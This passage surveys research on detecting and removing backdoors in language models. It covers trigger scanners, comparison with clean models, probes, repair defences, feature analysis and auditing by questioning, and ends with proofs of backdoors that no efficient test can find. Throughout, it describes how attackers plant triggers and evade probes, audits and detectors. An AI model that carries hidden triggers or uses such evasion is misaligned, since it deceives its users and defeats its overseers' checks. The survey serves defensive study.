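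Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Their scanner detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response to the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An earlier detector, ICLScan, found fewer of the fixed-response models even when the researchers gave it the payload.

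The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise none about 5.5% of the time, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$. The last step, which checks whether the answers have changed, also depends on the payload more than the rest of the method does. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Neither would detect a model that had begun to recommend a particular kettle, so a defender would need a separate measure for that.

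All 47 models had learned their backdoors during fine-tuning, and all the triggers were fixed strings. A model might reproduce poison from pretraining less readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

If a trigger is defined by its meaning, there may be no fixed string to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, searched a model with such a trigger for memorised poison and found only weak evidence of it. Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender believes is clean.

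They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. They then give both models a new prompt $x$ and add up the differences between their representations $h_\ell$ over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

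A high score means the suspect model is doing something the clean model did not learn to imitate. Prompts that resemble the trigger also score high, which gives a defender a clue to what the trigger is. One model had a backdoor that responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first.

The method ranks groups of prompts, and even a clean model would have a top-ranked group, so a person has to judge whether the result is suspicious. The researchers also included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics for the defender to find by chance.

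Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who adds a penalty during training to keep the suspect model's representations close to the clean model's. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But with the mildest penalty, applied to a broad set of prompts, the Harry Potter model's backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which is often enough to be dangerous. The Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, so a defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

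### Probing internal activity

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's representation. Researchers at Anthropic tried probes on their sleeper-agent models in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model was about to misbehave. They worked even when trained on general pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger.

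Such a probe could monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when someone supplies the trigger. It is less useful for testing a model in advance, because without the trigger it has nothing to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied experimental models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, so there is no written reasoning to inspect. The attacker controls training and replaces the vector that represents the trigger word with one learned for the attack. In models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, the backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time on the tasks used in training.

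Parekh could detect the backdoor reliably only with examples of triggered inputs. A probe trained on labelled triggered and clean inputs separated them perfectly. Three methods that used no triggered examples had AUROCs of 0.1%, 8.6% and 47%. Parekh counts all three as failures, but only the last is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The method that scored 0.1% measured each input's distance from the average, and it almost always rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. Reversing its scores would have separated the two almost perfectly, but a defender with no triggered examples would have no reason to reverse them.

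Parekh then tried five defences on the smallest model. None brought the attack's success rate below 100% while keeping accuracy on clean inputs above 95%. One defence used the true labels to find the direction in which triggered representations differed from clean ones and removed it, but the attack still succeeded every time. A signal that reveals a backdoor is therefore not necessarily what causes it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with ordinary language models that switched from English to French or German, although removing certain other signals did suppress the switch.

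A much simpler check may work for Parekh's attack. The altered word vector differs measurably from the original, so a defender with a clean copy of the vocabulary could compare the two without running the model.

### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

A defender can also skip detection and try to repair any suspect model. BEEAR searches for a shift in the model's internal representations that makes it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite the shift. The shift stands in for the unknown trigger, but the defender must define misbehaviour in advance. CROW needs only clean data, and it makes the model's representations change more smoothly between layers.

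Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared these two with two newer defences, RepGuard and DeCE. The attacks used rare words, a phrase or a writing style as the trigger, and targeted news topics, film reviews and harmful requests. In Llama 3.1, the average attack success rates after each defence were:

| Defence | Poison with wrong labels | Poison with correct labels |
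|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

Without a defence, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. The exact reductions are uncertain, because most of the undefended rates listed with these results match the ones the paper gives elsewhere for another model, Gemma 2. The difference between BEEAR and RepGuard is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

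However, CROW does not always work against wrong-label attacks. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LoRA adapters with backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. With CROW, the average attack success rate went from 76.8% to 74.6% in Llama 3, from 73.7% to 71.7% in Llama 3.1, and from 78.2% to 78.6% in Mistral. Halloran and Bhatt also found only a small reduction with the same kind of payload. But Zeng and colleagues also included harmful requests in their tests, where CROW cut the success rate of wrong-label attacks to between 11.6% and 16.8%. The teams trained their backdoors differently, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

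Huo and colleagues propose a repair that needs a trusted copy of the base model. They average that model's representations of harmful requests and of harmless ones, and the difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing. While the suspect model runs, their patch pushes its representations back in roughly that direction. This was the best result in their comparison, but the attacks still succeeded between 39.0% and 50.1% of the time on average. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell only slightly. Because the patch strengthens refusals, it would not stop a payload such as praise for a product.

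### Why defences work on some backdoors and not others

Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the split between correct and wrong labels. Each number in a model's representation usually reflects several concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the representation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for one recognisable pattern.

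The researchers ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same texts, with and without the trigger. For each of these four conditions, they measured the margin $g$ by which the model favoured the attacker's label over the correct one. With C for clean, B for backdoored and T for inputs with the trigger, the total change is

$$g_{BT} - g_C = (g_{CT} - g_C) + (g_B - g_C) + I$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the trigger on a clean model, and the second is the effect of the poisoned weights on clean text. $I$ is the remainder, which appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are combined. For a phrase trigger with wrong labels, the total was 18.7, of which the trigger alone contributed 0.5, the weights alone almost nothing, and $I$ 18.2.

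They then sorted the features that contributed most by how strongly each one responded in the four conditions. The table gives one example of each type:

| Feature type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
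| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature is nearly inactive until the backdoor activates, while a mixed feature is also part of the model's normal work. In Gemma 2 on news topics, the top 60 features for backdoors from wrongly labelled poison included 27 to 35 interaction features and 9 to 13 mixed ones, depending on the trigger. For backdoors from correctly labelled poison, they included 10 to 16 interaction features and 23 to 26 mixed ones.

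This fits how a model learns from wrongly and correctly labelled poison, since only the trigger can explain a wrong label, while the rest of the text also supports a correct one. Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CROW work by removing a separate backdoor mechanism, which correctly labelled poison mostly doesn't create. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between the types of feature and how well the defences work. Huo and colleagues' results suggest that something else also matters.

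To test suspicious features, Zeng and colleagues reset them to the values they would have in the original pretrained model. In Llama 3.1, this cut the attack's average success rate to 5.6% for wrongly labelled poison and 7.1% for correctly labelled poison. The highest remaining rate in any of the three models was 28.2%. These results show that the features help produce the payload, but they overstate what a defender could achieve. In each case, the researchers reported the lowest success rate they found without much loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, so they couldn't choose the best setting this way.

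### Questioning the model

Auditors can also question a model and look for strange answers. Draganov and colleagues did this with models poisoned by Phantom Transfer, an attack that plants a preference through harmless-looking text. They asked the models directly about their favourite thing, their loyalties, and what they should remember to mention or leave out. GPT-5 then judged whether the answers seemed suspicious.

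For the plain version of the attack, which makes models favour Ronald Reagan in any context, GPT-5 raised the alarm in every evaluation of all four student models. It also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean Gemma 3. In the triggered version, where a mention of Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism, the results were much weaker:

| Model | Plain version flagged | Triggered version flagged |
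|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 10% |

The questions didn't mention Reagan, so nothing in them would prompt a model with the triggered version to show its preference. Draganov and colleagues conclude that such backdoors evade audits. Gemma 3 is an exception, and the only student model for which they had a clean version to compare.

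Even when GPT-5 flagged a model, its explanation gave little indication of what was wrong. For the plain version, its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations of GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma 3, and none for the other two models. For the triggered version, GPT-5 never identified a backdoor from the answers to direct questions, even in the 80% of Gemma 3 evaluations that it flagged.

The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another over several turns and a third rates the conversation. With its standard instructions, Petri rated, on a scale up to 10, how much the models needed attention. Models with the plain version scored between 6.2 and 7.8 and the clean model scored 6.4, so the ratings would not have revealed the attack.

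### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every method described so far might improve with further research. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

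Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $T$ that runs in a reasonable time gives the same verdict on both almost equally often:

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks so fast as $\lambda$ grows that it soon makes no practical difference.

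Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, but a program can check one without the key. The backdoored classifier checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't let anyone make new ones.

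Unlike this construction, the second one protects the backdoor from someone who inspects the weights, even if that person also has the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model that start from randomly chosen features. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Nobody can tell those numbers from truly random ones without solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

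The proofs are about classifiers, and the stronger one does not cover large language models. But they rule out any general test that could certify that a classifier from an untrusted supplier has no backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, including the source of its random numbers. They also consider adding random noise to every input, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change an input.

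### Why the proof does not cover an attacker who only supplies data

In both constructions, the attacker delivers the finished model. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can't choose the random numbers or write a signature check into the weights, so the model has to learn the trigger from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable, and cited the success of spectral signatures. That reason is weaker now because Qi and colleagues later designed poison that largely evaded such detectors.

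*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned labels can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic signature check is. Suppose an attacker labels 500 examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and a model trained on them follows the rule with an error rate of at most 2% on both triggered and clean inputs. A defender who obtains 500 examples of the same kind, labelled by the same rule, can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule about as well. Any rule that an attacker can install through labels can therefore also be learned from examples.

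Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When reconstructing the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, the attack did no better than chance.

The theorem covers only attacks in which the labels encode the rule. This excludes gradient-matched poison, because there the attacker fits the inputs themselves to the trigger. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and does not address whether the defender could find the first one or tell that the model has a backdoor. A company could collect such examples from its logs after an attack, but someone checking a newly downloaded model would have none.
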